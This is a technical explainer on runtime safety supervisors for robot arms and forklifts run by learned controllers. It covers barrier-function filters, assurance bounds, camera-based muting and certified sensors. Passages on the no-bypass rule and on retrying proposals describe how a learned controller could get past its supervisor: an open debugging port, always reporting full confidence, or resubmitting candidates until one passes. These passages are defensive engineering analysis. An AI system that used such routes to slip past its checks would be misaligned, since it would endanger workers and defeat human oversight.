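Römer and colleagues applied the switching rule to arms working close to people. Their learned controllers produce several actions at a time, which the software joins into a smooth path. Every millisecond, the supervisor checks the next short piece of this path followed by a complete stop. It calculates the space the arm would sweep and everywhere the person could reach in that time, given limits on human speed and measurement error. If this motion meets the contact rule, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise,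 it carries out the stop that the supervisor verified in the previous cycle, so a checked stop is always available.

The arm brakes along its intended path instead of swerving, because swerving could move it into a position missing from its training data, where learned controllers often fail. In 30 trials of a sorting task beside a person, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with this supervisor and 77% without it. Across all the tasks with people, the unsupervised arms broke the safety rule in 56% of time steps on average, while the supervised arms never did.

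### Control barrier functions

The switching rule can only pass on the network's command or replace it. A control barrier function also allows commands in between. The engineer defines a function h of the robot's state x so that h(x) ≥ 0 means safe and zero marks the boundary. The supervisor then accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h can fall quickly far from the boundary, but only slowly near it, and it cannot fall at all on the boundary. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance.

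Suppose h is the distance in metres from the gripper to a glass bottle, and α(h) = 10h. The gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. It can slide past the bottle at any speed, because sideways motion does not reduce the distance.

If the network's command u_des breaks the condition, the supervisor looks for the nearest command that satisfies it:

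minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

For most robots dh/dt depends linearly on the command u. The problem is then a quadratic program, with a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear constraints, and standard software can solve it quickly. If the gripper is 5 centimetres from the bottle and the network commands 0.8 metres per second towards it and 0.3 sideways, the supervisor reduces the speed towards the bottle to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

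This calculation assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. With h = d and α(h) = 10h, the joint in the earlier example could approach its limit at 2 rad/s from 0.2 radians away, but it can stop safely from that distance only at 1.81 rad/s or less. Staying within the permitted speed would also require it to slow down at 20 rad/s², twice its maximum deceleration. The engineer can correct this by including the braking distance in the barrier, as h = d − vτ − v²/(2a), which makes the safe set the same as the recoverable set.

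Digital controllers act once per cycle, so they need a version of the barrier condition for discrete steps. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) give it as h(next state) ≥ ρh(current state), with ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, the safety margin h can shrink by at most half each cycle. They used barrier functions while training a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, and the robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Omitting the filter saves computation on the robot, but it puts the safety behaviour back inside the network, leaving no separate logic to certify.

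### Filtering vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier functions behind vision-language-action models like the one that controls the packing arm. Three of their experiments used the same model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and the same family of simulated tests.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) created these tests, called SafeLIBERO, in *VLSA*. They made two versions of each of 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with an obstacle near the target in one and in the arm's way in the other. Each of the 32 scenes has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. In their filter, a vision-language model first identifies the most dangerous obstacle. Other software then locates the obstacle and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and a quadratic program keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, from touching the first.

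The unfiltered model collided in 83% of episodes and the filtered one in 31%. Task success rose from 58% to 68% with the filter, because fewer collisions meant fewer knocked-over objects getting in the way. Solving the quadratic program took 0.356 milliseconds per step. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the system misidentified obstacles or misjudged their positions, though some involved parts of the arm that the filter ignores.

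*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended protection to the whole arm and any object it holds. Its filter divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation for h in the free space, with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface. The solution is a smooth barrier function, shaped like a stretched membrane pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else, so the filter doesn't need a separate shape for each obstacle. Each sample point on the arm and the held object adds a constraint to the quadratic program.

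They also retested the earlier filter under the same conditions as their own, with stricter collision detection and correct obstacle labels. The new filter, which protects the whole arm, reduced collisions from 27% to 9% of episodes, but task success fell from 68% to 56%. The share of episodes that succeeded without any collision was about the same, at 54% for the earlier filter and 52% for the new one. Most of the extra protection therefore turned successes that involved a collision into failures without one. That tradeoff is worthwhile near a person, but perhaps not around cardboard boxes.

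Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, built a filter that handles moving obstacles. Asking a large vision-language model what to avoid takes too long to repeat at every step. They found that one attention head in π0.5, a small component that weights different parts of the image, reliably picks out the object π0.5 is about to approach. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle and tracks each one at every step.

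A comparison filter received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. With moving obstacles, this filter barely helped. Collisions occurred in an average of 71% of episodes, against 76% with no filter and 27% with the tracking filter. With stationary obstacles, the tracking filter did somewhat worse than the comparison filter, with collisions in 27% of episodes against 21%.

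| Filter and test | Collisions without and with filter | Task success without and with filter | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, original test | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% | 0.36 ms, quadratic program only |
| The same filter, retested by Wilkinson and colleagues | 77% → 27% | 49% → 68% | not given |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, whole arm | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% | 8.5 ms, barrier and quadratic program |
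| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% | 49 ms, including obstacle tracking |

Solving a quadratic program takes between a fraction of a millisecond and about 11 milliseconds, but the tracking filter as a whole uses almost all of its 50-millisecond cycle, mainly to find the obstacles. The test scenes were designed to cause collisions, so the collision rates are a poor estimate of how often such a filter would fail in a factory.

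Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka FR3 arm at 150 cycles per second. The arm completed two pick-and-place tasks in a row while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. This shows that the method can run in real time on hardware, but a few demonstrations are not enough to establish a collision rate.

Avoiding a collision doesn't help the network finish its task. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how a robot can stay safely in front of an obstacle indefinitely, because the nearest safe command never leads around it. The paper proposes adding a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle. Corrections can also push the arm into positions missing from the network's training data, which *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses with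 more varied demonstrations.

In Römer and colleagues' sorting task, a barrier-function filter that moved the arm away from the person succeeded in 43% of trials, compared with 80% for braking along the path. In SafeLIBERO, filtering usually raised success, but most of the obstacles stood still and the arm had to get around them. Taken together, the results favor braking when the obstacle is likely to leave.

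### What industry certifies

All of these filters are research software, and none of the groups reports a Performance Level for its filter. Certified functions on industrial robots are mostly fixed limits and zones, such as a speed cap, a range of joint angles or an area that triggers a stop when somebody enters it. Barrier functions are also starting to reach commercial robots. *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* promotes them as a way to test new motion software without endangering people or equipment. Its author, Singletary, heads 3Laws, which sells safety software for robots. A tool can be useful for development without being a certified safety function.

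The biggest obstacle to certification is the description of the surroundings, which in these experiments often comes from neural networks. A wrong description invalidates the guarantee even if the rest of the filter works perfectly. The mathematics is a smaller obstacle. A safety controller could check the joint's braking distance with a few multiplications, which take the same time in every cycle. A quadratic program is harder to certify because many solvers repeat a calculation until the answer is good enough, so the designer must prove an upper limit on the time.

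### The "small brain, big brain" objection

A more basic objection is that a checker simple enough to certify cannot interpret what a complex controller is doing. Binet, in *The “Small Brain vs. Big Brain” Problem in Autonomous Robotics*, compares the problem to malware whose developers deliberately include forbidden words. The words trigger a crude keyword filter, which stops a capable language model from examining the malware.

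At the packing bench, a worker might hold out a hand for a bottle. The network may recognise this as a handover, but the safety controller only detects a gripper approaching a hand. If the controller stops the arm, it blocks a useful and harmless action, but if its limits are loose enough to allow any approach, it may also let the arm hit the worker. The forklift whose safety sensors mistook trailer walls for obstacles had a similar problem.

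The usual reply, as with the doer-checker pattern, is that the checker only has to establish that the robot can still reach a safe state, which doesn't require understanding the task. At 1.81 rad/s, the joint in the earlier example stops 0.2 seconds after the need arises, so the supervisor only has to predict 0.2 seconds of motion. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in that time, and the supervisor can allow for movement in every direction without guessing which one they will take.

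Limiting only the energy of a possible impact can work even for a handover. Römer and colleagues tested such a supervisor on an arm that took blocks from a person's hand under the control of a vision-language-action model. With the supervisor, the arm succeeded in 80% of 30 trials and never exceeded the limit. Without it, the arm succeeded in 77% but exceeded the limit at some point in every trial. Because the supervisor made any contact gentle, it did not need to recognise a handover.

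In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) instead use a large network to interpret the instruction and images, and a small network to choose the action. The small network receives a short list of numbers from the large one, along with measurements from simple safety sensors, such as the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. Because the small network has only two layers of 32 units, a verification program can search for inputs that lead to unsafe actions, covering every list the large network could send.

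For indoor navigation with a vision-language-action model, the program certified 91% of the small network's input space. Outside that region, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces it if necessary. In simulation, the shield reduced the violation rate from 2.7% to zero, but task success fell from 80% to 68%. On a real wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collisions in 28% of runs without it, with the same task success. This is encouraging, but with only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The certificate is also statistical. In the simulated tests, the target was 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe.

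The reply to the objection holds for hazards that physics makes predictable over a short time, such as collisions, excessive speed and joints hitting their stops, but not for a robot that puts a glass too close to the edge of a table, which Corsi and colleagues give as an example of a danger outside their method. Even if the arm moves slowly, touches nobody and can stop at any moment, the glass may still fall ten minutes later when somebody bumps the table. Recognising this danger requires knowing what the object is and what people are likely to do around it, which distance and speed measurements do not show.

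Some researchers therefore train the filter to follow safety rules written in ordinary language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports fewer collisions with such filters, but collision rates remained high on grasping and wiping tasks when the filter worked from camera images. A learned filter is also a neural network, so a designer who relied on it for a safety function would have to certify it, with the same difficulties as certifying the controller it supervises.

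## What the supervisor's guarantee depends on

Much of the appeal of a Simplex system is that developers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically what the supervisor must do for this to hold and how much poor sensors undermine it.

The supervisor's guarantee assumes a worst-case controller, which may have access to the true state of the robot and its surroundings, the sensor noise, and the supervisor's current list of permitted actions. The developer may also replace the controller in the middle of a run. A guarantee that holds under these assumptions also holds for later versions of the network.

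### When a developer can change the controller freely

Under the no-bypass rule, the robot carries out the controller's command only if the supervisor permits it, and otherwise switches to the fallback. The controller must have no other route to the motors. At the packing bench, a debugging port left open between the AI computer and the drives would break this rule. If the network could write to the port in 1% of cycles, unsafe motions would occur at least 1% as often as the network chooses them, and nobody has an upper limit for how often it does.

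Information from the network can also create a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that skips its check when the network reports high confidence. A network that always reported full confidence would then never be checked. The supervisor can safely use the network's suggestions to narrow the list of permitted actions, because narrowing the list cannot add new actions.

The other condition is that the set of actions the supervisor permits in each cycle contains no unsafe action. An action is safe if it leaves the robot in its recoverable set. For the joint that was approaching its end stop, the permitted set might contain every speed up to 1.6 radians per second. If one of those speeds is unsafe, some controller will eventually choose it. The probability that the worst possible controller gets an unsafe action past the supervisor therefore equals the probability that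 the permitted set contains one.

Given both conditions and a sound fallback, the probability that the robot breaks its safety requirement during a run is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

- **Γ** is the probability that the true state at some point lies outside the range of states the supervisor considers possible.
- **εₜ** is the probability that the supervisor's calculation in cycle t permits an action that would be unsafe somewhere in that range. The sum runs over all cycles.
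- **η** is the risk left over from the design, for example that the fallback brakes less strongly than the engineers calculated.

None of the three terms in the bound depends on the controller, so the bound is the same for every network, and a bad network only triggers the fallback more often.

Small error probabilities add up over many cycles. A supervisor that runs 100 times a second completes 2.88 million cycles in an eight-hour shift. If its calculation had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong in each cycle, those chances would add up to about 0.3% per shift.

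The bound covers a single supervisor on a single route to the motors. Wan and colleagues say that it would have to be derived again for several gates on separate channels, which matters for robots with safety logic in every joint. The Simplex switching rule and barrier filters are both special cases of the theory. With perfect sensors and a correct model, the bound reduces to η.

### How retrying defeats a check on single actions

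Some supervisors test each proposed action as it arrives instead of calculating a safe set. They may use a learned critic or a batch of random simulations, and they accept a small error rate. If such a check admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, the risk may be tolerable for a single proposal, but it grows if the controller can try again after a rejection.

Many planners generate a number of candidates and use whichever passes first. If all the candidates are unsafe and the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

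1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

for k candidates. With 10 candidates this is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. The planner doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. It only needs varied proposals and permission to retry, which is how developers normally run these systems.

How much retrying raises the rate depends on how the check's mistakes on different candidates are related. The rate stays at 5% if the check makes the same mistake on every candidate, but with ten candidates it rises to 50% if the mistakes never coincide. An engineer who doesn't know how the mistakes are related has to plan for the worst case, which is 50%.

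A stricter check helps, but the safety argument then depends on the number of candidates. With 50 independent candidates, an error rate of about 0.1% for each keeps the chance of at least one error near 5%. If a developer later raises the number to 500 to improve the robot's performance, that chance rises to 39%, even though the supervisor hasn't changed.

A certified set avoids the problem because it contains only safe actions, and the supervisor checks every proposal against the same boundary. The controller can't find an unsafe action inside the set, however many proposals it submits.

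### What the sensors cannot tell apart

A supervisor can calculate such a set only if its sensors distinguish the situations that require different decisions. Suppose the crate at the packing bench contains crumpled paper. The arm may reach in quickly if there is only paper, but not if a worker's hand is under it.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every possible decision rule:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

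Here ᾱ is the probability that the supervisor permits something unsafe when the hand is there, and β is the probability that it refuses the quick motion when there is only paper. The quantity δ measures how differently the sensors respond in the two situations. It is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any pattern of readings, so it is 0 if the readings are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

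Suppose δ = 0.3 and the factory wants the supervisor to approve a quick reach 95% of the time when the crate holds only paper. A hand in the crate can lower the probability of the sensor readings that lead to approval by at most 30 percentage points, so the supervisor would still approve the quick reach at least 65% of the time with a hand there. If the factory instead insists that the supervisor approve no more than 1% of quick reaches when a hand is in the crate, the supervisor must refuse at least 69% of the harmless ones. Achieving 95% and 1% together requires sensors with δ of at least 0.94.

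More readings may help, but slowly. In a common sensor model with linear measurements and Gaussian noise, the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If the two situations differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit is 0.05 for one reading and 0.5 for a hundred. If the paper completely hides the hand from every sensor, δ stays at zero however long the supervisor waits.

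The bench can still be run safely, even though no processing of the readings can tell the supervisor which situation it is in. The designer can add a guard that keeps hands out of the crate, so the dangerous situation cannot arise. The supervisor can permit only motions that are safe in both situations, such as reaching in slowly and with little force. Failing that, it can use the fallback.

### Deterministic logic moves the risk into sensing

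A typical supervision layer uses deterministic logic. If engineers have shown that this logic never permits an action outside the safe set for its inputs, every εₜ is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. Wan and colleagues recommend this design because the remaining statistical risk then lies in estimating the state of the robot and its surroundings.

The supervisor needs a range of possible values from its sensors rather than a single best guess. If the sensors place a person between 0.9 and 1.3 metres away, the supervisor should permit only motions that would be safe at every distance in that range, which usually means motions that are safe at 0.9 metres. Safety depends on the range containing the true distance, however wide the range is. A better sensor gives a narrower range, which lets the arm work faster.

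Designers can easily overestimate how often all the ranges in a state estimate are correct at once. An arm's state might include 13 quantities: the angles and speeds of six joints and the distance to one person. If each has its own 95% range and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are correct at once only 51% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the designer has to widen each range from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations to guarantee 95% for all of them, however the errors are related. The guarantee must also cover the whole run, because a range that is very likely to be right at any given moment may still be wrong at some point during the day.

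The guarantee also requires the sensors' error rate to hold whichever controller is driving the robot, which limits how freely engineers can retrain the network. If they measure how often a camera misses people while the present network moves the packing arm, that rate may not apply after retraining. A retrained network might, for example, hold the elbow higher and block the camera's view of the worker. Wan and colleagues make this point about statistical ranges that engineers calibrate on one system's motions. The problem is worse on a mobile robot, because the network decides where the onboard cameras go and what they point at.

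Joint angle sensors largely avoid this problem. Their errors depend on the hardware, temperature and wear, all of which engineers can study without knowing what the learned controller will do next. Detecting people is much harder. A supervisor that recognises them in camera images usually needs a neural network, and that network's misses become part of Γ. The safety function then contains a learned component with no specification and an unlimited input space, which are the same reasons the controller was excluded from it.

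The detector is still easier to certify than the controller. Whether a picture contains a person is a question with a right answer, so testers can label it. The developer can also leave the detector unchanged for years while the controller goes through dozens of versions. It is therefore reasonable to certify a detector before a controller, but somebody still has to establish how often the detector misses people.

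### NVIDIA's outside-in blueprint

The software behind the trailer-loading forklift is NVIDIA's open-source Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint. In NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, "outside-in" means that cameras in the building monitor the area, whereas "inside-out" protection relies on sensors on the robot. Fixed cameras can see round corners and over racks, and the robot's movements do not change where they point.

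NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* describes the path from image to command, which has four main stages.

| Stage | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception pipeline | neural networks detect and track people and vehicles, and software turns their movements into events | the network never detects the person |
| Safety AI Monitor | checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data | the image looks normal, but the network misses the person |
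| Safety Event Integrator | combines events from several cameras and drops those that are uncertain or late | a real entry falls below the confidence threshold |
| Safety Decision Maker | a state machine that sends commands to the robot | its record is wrong because an event never arrived |

The input monitor deals with blocked cameras and changes in lighting, but it may not raise an alarm when a worker in dark clothing crouches beside a dark pallet, because there may be nothing wrong with the image.

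Combining cameras reduces misses, but less so when the cameras fail for the same reasons. If each of two cameras misses 1% of people and the misses are independent, both miss one person in 10,000. But two cameras running the same network tend to fail on the same unusual postures and clothes. If a tenth of each camera's misses have such a shared cause, both miss about one person in 900. Setting a high confidence threshold for the event "person entered" reduces false events but will also lose some real entries.

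NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the safety part of the blueprint receives detections from a separate perception system, which the user installs first. Integrators also write their own decision logic for each site, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)*. The blueprint's miss rate therefore varies with the cameras, the network, the thresholds and the building.

The state machine can run on the isolated safety island or on the main processor. The guide gives full instructions for running it on the main processor, including on ordinary desktop hardware. That is convenient for development, but a fault in the main processor could then disable both the detection and the decision.

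### Counting people into a trailer

In the trailer-loading example, software draws a virtual tripwire across the trailer's entrance and marks a restricted area near the gate. The state machine tracks whether the forklift is inside the trailer, how many people are inside, and whether anyone is in the restricted area. It adds one to the count when someone crosses the tripwire going in and subtracts one when someone comes out. It mutes the forklift's own safety system only if the forklift is inside, the count is zero and the restricted area is clear.

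The count is a sensible way to distinguish situations that look alike. Someone crouching behind a stack of boxes may be hidden from every camera, so the current images look the same as those of an empty trailer. The record of the person walking in distinguishes the two cases.

But the whole decision now depends on that record. If the network misses a person at the tripwire, the count stays at zero and the forklift's protection may switch off with somebody inside. The network might also count two people who walk in close together as one, and the count would then return to zero when the first leaves, while the second is still inside. Errors that leave the count too high, such as a missed exit, are harmless because they only keep the forklift slow.

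The restricted area gives the system another chance to detect the same person on the way in. Detection there uses the same kind of network, though, and the warning clears once the person enters the trailer. NVIDIA says that the cameras also monitor the trailer's interior, so an integrator could compare the count with what they detect there, but the decision rule in the example code doesn't.

The example handles technical faults more thoroughly. If the connection to the safety software fails, messages arrive out of sequence, or all the sensors drop out, the state machine locks in the safe condition. It keeps commanding the forklift to restore its protection until an outside controller requests release after all faults have cleared.

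Two details would need attention at a real site. The connection sends a heartbeat every two seconds, so a state machine that allows three missed heartbeats needs about six seconds to detect a dead link, unless another timeout trips sooner. The state machine also resets its internal record on release. If this sets the count to zero, somebody has to make sure the trailer is empty first.

### Why muting is riskier than an extra stop

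A camera network that can only order extra stops cannot weaken the forklift's own protection, because it can only remove motions from the permitted set. Suggestions that only narrow a supervisor's list are harmless for much the same reason.

When a network that can mute a driverless forklift's own sensors wrongly reports that a trailer is empty, those sensors no longer limit the risk, and their Performance Level doesn't apply while they are muted. How often this leads to an injury depends on other things, including where the person in the trailer is standing and whether the forklift is moving towards them.

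Muting makes practical sense because extra stops would not help a forklift whose own sensors already slow it to a crawl. NVIDIA calls the example "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing organisation. Such an inspection can find errors in the logic and gaps in the fault handling. It doesn't measure how many warehouse workers the cameras will miss, and NVIDIA's descriptions of the blueprint give no figure for that.

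A less drastic option would be to shrink the forklift's protective zone inside the trailer instead of muting it. Certified sensors often let a safety controller select among zones that an engineer has defined in advance. The smaller zone would have to fit between the forklift and the trailer walls, which may leave the forklift too little room to stop.

### Certified sensors that do not recognise anything

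Safety laser scanners, the usual choice for mobile robots, do not need neural networks because they detect objects without having to identify them as people. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam around the robot and times the reflections. If something large enough reflects light from inside the protective zone, the scanner switches off its safety outputs.

The 2025 edition of IEC 61496-3 defines how manufacturers must test these scanners. The scanner must detect specified test pieces with a minimum probability anywhere in its detection zone. A tolerance zone surrounds the detection zone. Detection is less certain there, so designers must allow for it when they set safety distances. The tests include dark surfaces, lamps, background reflections and interference from a second scanner. Robots normally use Type 3 scanners, which must lock their outputs off within the response time if a single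 fault destroys their detection capability, and within five seconds if the fault only weakens it.

According to Hokuyo's *The standards for safety LiDAR*, a safety laser scanner must reach PL d (Category 3), SIL 2 and Type 3. These scanners are established products, but most monitor only a single plane. In Wessling (2026), *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, Knut Sandven, chief executive of the sensor maker Sonair, says that a scanner at leg height can miss a person leaning towards the robot or a shelf that overhangs its path. Integrators compensate with larger distances and lower speeds.

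Sonair's sensor uses ultrasound to cover a volume instead. It emits a pulse and receives the echoes with an array of small microphones. Each echo's delay gives the distance, and the differences in its arrival time across the array give the direction. The sensor builds a three-dimensional set of points from each pulse, 13 to 18 times a second, and switches off its outputs if a point lies in the protective zone.

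The detection tests in the existing standard were written for light, so Sonair had to restate them for sound. Its *ADAR One user manual* describes the resulting test pieces: a cylinder 70 millimetres across, wrapped in two layers of corduroy, to represent a lower leg, and one 155 millimetres across to represent a torso seen from the side. The *ADAR One Technical Datasheet* (2026) gives a safety range of 2.5 metres for the leg and 3 metres for the torso, over most of the field of view.

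This kind of test works because an object's physical properties predict how hard it is to detect. A thicker cylinder reflects more sound than a thinner one of the same material, so a sensor that reliably detects the 70-millimetre cylinder will also detect most larger legs. Nobody can choose an equivalent test piece for a neural network, because no simple measurement would predict which person is hardest for it to detect. It might detect a child at ten metres and miss an adult carrying a large box.

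The manual also warns that fur, faux fur and other very soft fabrics absorb ultrasound and reduce the probability of detection, and that sharp edges give weak echoes. The integrator has to run separate tests where such clothing is possible. The sensor and the object must not approach each other faster than 5 metres per second or turn relative to each other faster than 30 degrees per second. A robot that makes a quarter turn in less than three seconds would exceed the rotation limit.

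A faster response also means more false stops. At its fastest setting, the sensor reacts within 112 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 22 centimetres, not including its braking distance. An integrator who wants fewer false stops can require detections in two more consecutive pulses, but this raises the reaction time to 223 milliseconds and the distance to 45 centimetres.

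exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) puts the sensor at PL d with Category 2 and confirms that it is suitable for functions up to SIL 2. The certified safety function is to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" above a certain size in a protective zone. Like the laser scanner, the sensor reacts to a pallet as it would to a leg.

### Published miss rates

The certificate gives the sensor a PFHD of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This equals the rate of dangerous internal faults that the sensor's own tests do not detect, which exida lists as 150 per billion hours. The PFHD doesn't include misses that occur without a component failure, such as when a worker in a fur coat walks into the zone and the echo is too weak. The manual covers detection separately, through the test cylinders and the conditions of use.

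Safety standards take such misses into account. SICK, a large German maker of safety sensors, notes that a sensor's Type also reflects how reliably it detects objects, including under interfering light and with different surfaces. But manufacturers usually publish the object size, range and PFHD without the probability of missing a person.

One exception is a radar sensor that detects movement up to 5 metres away. SICK's *safeRS3 Operating Instructions* (2022) list a "decision probability" greater than 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which appears to mean that fewer than one decision in four million is wrong. This shows that a manufacturer can quantify detection reliability, but the figure applies to a target with a stated radar reflectivity, so it is not a miss rate for all people in all postures.

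There appears to be no comparable published figure for a safety-rated detector that uses a neural network. Agility Robotics, which is developing one for Digit 5, says that AI safety performance should be quantifiable and that developers should measure a model's failures and watch for drift after deployment, but it has not yet published a miss rate. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German research project on humanoids, aims to detect people all around the robot at PL d and SIL 2. Standards have begun to allow for such detectors. The specification IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects, which the laser scanner standard leaves out, and newer documents directly address AI in safety functions.

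If people enter a robot's danger zone four times an hour, the demand rate in Sonair's manual, a convincing figure would have to show that the detector misses fewer than about one entry in four million. That would keep missed entries below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d. ISO 13849 doesn't define PL d this way, since PFHD is a rate of faults rather than misses, but a miss has much the same consequence for the person in the zone.

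Demonstrating that rate takes three million hours, the same as for the learned controller. At four entries an hour, this means about 12 million independent entries without a miss, or more than 340 years at one site. Recorded video and simulation can supply many more examples, provided they resemble what the cameras will record. A test with 30,000 entries and no misses would support a limit of one miss in 10,000 entries, but at four entries an hour, a detector at that limit would still miss somebody about every three and a half months.

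## Certified microcontrollers in each joint

The safety microcontroller in each joint relies on sensors inside that joint, so it does not have to detect people. Because engineers understand well how these sensors fail, joint-level safety can reach a high Performance Level today.

### Inside a joint drive

Most robot joints contain a permanent-magnet synchronous motor. The rotor carries magnets, and three windings around it create a magnetic field that pulls the rotor round. The motor keeps turning only while this field rotates in step with the rotor. The power stage produces the field with six transistors, which connect the windings to the supply in rapid pulses. Each winding has an upper transistor that lets current in and a lower one that lets it out.

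A control processor times these pulses. It receives a target angle, speed or torque from the robot's main computer, where the learned controller runs, and adjusts the current until the encoders, which measure shaft angle, show that the joint has reached the target. In humanoid robots, according to Texas Instruments' *Motor Control in Humanoid Robots* (2025), position updates come 1,000 to 4,000 times a second and current regulation runs at more than 10,000 cycles a second. A gearbox reduces the motor's speed and increases its torque, so a hundred turns of the motor may turn the joint once.

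The control processor carries out a dangerous command just as it would a safe one. The safety microcontroller therefore gets its own encoder readings, compares them with stored limits, and can block the pulses to the power stage whatever the control processor does. Synapticon, a German maker of joint drives, puts this logic on a separate board. Its *SOMANET Safe Motion* shows the board between the processor board and the power board, where it can intercept the signals without extra cables.

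The safety microcontroller can stop the motor but cannot drive it. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019), a companion to the German handbook on ISO 13849, explains that nearly all drive safety functions only monitor. The motor control and power stage have a single channel, so if either fails, the drive may be unable to brake. The only response left is to remove the torque and let the joint coast.

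### Safe torque off

Designers used to remove a motor's torque with relays in its supply. The typical approach today, according to Staebler and Vanjari's *Introduction to Functional Safety for high-voltage systems*, is to electronically block the pulses that switch the motor's power transistors. This works because a broken power stage cannot turn a motor by itself. A transistor that fails as a short circuit usually blows a fuse or destroys its neighbours, and Werner and colleagues rule out random faults producing the complicated pulse pattern that a rotating field requires.

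Two simultaneous transistor faults can still make the rotor jerk by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of magnetic pole pairs. With ten pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, the rotor jumps by up to 18 degrees, which turns the joint 0.18 degrees and moves the end of a 0.8-metre arm 2.5 millimetres. This is harmless at the packing bench, but Werner and colleagues warn that it could injure somebody who is clamping a cutting tool by hand.

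A drive that has to tolerate a fault needs two ways to block the pulses. One channel can disable the three upper transistors and the other the three lower ones. Current has to enter through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one, so either channel alone can stop the motor. A reference design from Texas Instruments instead cuts two different power supplies to the gate drivers, the chips that switch the transistors. A drive that relies only on an "enable" input to its ordinary microprocessor reaches PL b at most.

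Removing a signal triggers safe torque off, just as removing the run signal stops the packing arm. Synapticon's *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)* describes two channels that must both be active before the motor can produce torque.

The arm rarely needs both channels, so one can fail unnoticed. If a test would interrupt the machine's work and there is no practical way to avoid this, IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in drives, allows testing as rarely as once a year for PL d in Category 3. For PL e, it requires a test every three months in Category 3 and every day in Category 4.

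### The other safety functions

| Function | What the drive measures | What it compares this with | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop 1 | speed while braking, or only the elapsed time | a minimum deceleration, or a fixed delay | torque off |
| Safe stop 2 | speed while braking | a minimum deceleration | torque off |
| Safe operating stop | position and speed at standstill | a small window around the stopping point | torque off |
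| Safely limited speed | speed | a speed limit | torque off or a controlled stop |
| Safely limited position | joint angle | end positions | torque off or a monitored standstill |
| Safely limited torque | torque | a torque limit | a safe stop |
| Safe brake control | nothing | nothing | the brake closes if its current disappears |

Safe stop 1 is the drive's category 1 stop. The time-controlled version does not check that the joint is slowing down during the delay. Suppose the elbow is turning at 1.5 radians per second, the delay is 0.3 seconds, and a faulty drive accelerates at 10 rad/s² instead of braking. The elbow reaches 4.5 radians per second and turns 52 degrees before it loses torque. The ramp-monitored version checks throughout the delay that the joint is slowing at a minimum rate or faster, so it detects the fault within milliseconds. Werner and colleagues consider this version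 essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tons and could break loose.

Synapticon's *Safe stop functions* rates the time-controlled version PL e regardless of the joint's encoders, because that version does not use them. The ramp-monitored version reaches PL d or PL e, depending on the encoders. The time-controlled version can therefore have the higher grade even though it protects people less.

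Safe stop 2, the category 2 stop, ends in a safe operating stop, in which the motor holds its position and the drive monitors it. The packing arm could use this stop to hold a bottle in the air while a worker reaches into the crate. If the joint drifts outside the allowed window around that position, the drive removes the torque and the brake has to hold the arm.

A moving joint needs time to slow to a new speed limit. Synapticon's *Safe Limited Speed (SLS) and Safe Maximum Speed (SMS)* describes a start delay, then a period in which the joint must slow at a minimum rate, after which the limit applies. With a delay of 20 milliseconds and a minimum deceleration of 5 rad/s², an elbow moving at 1.5 rad/s has 260 milliseconds to reach a limit of 0.3 rad/s. Each drive can store four such limits, for example for zones at different distances from a person. It can also enforce a permanent maximum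 speed, which needs no command and protects against absurd targets from the learned controller.

A position limit again needs a margin for the stopping distance. The designer should calculate that distance for a coasting joint, since a fault may have disabled the motor's braking. A joint moving at 2 rad/s that can brake within 0.2 radians needs 0.4 radians if only friction slows it, at perhaps 5 rad/s².

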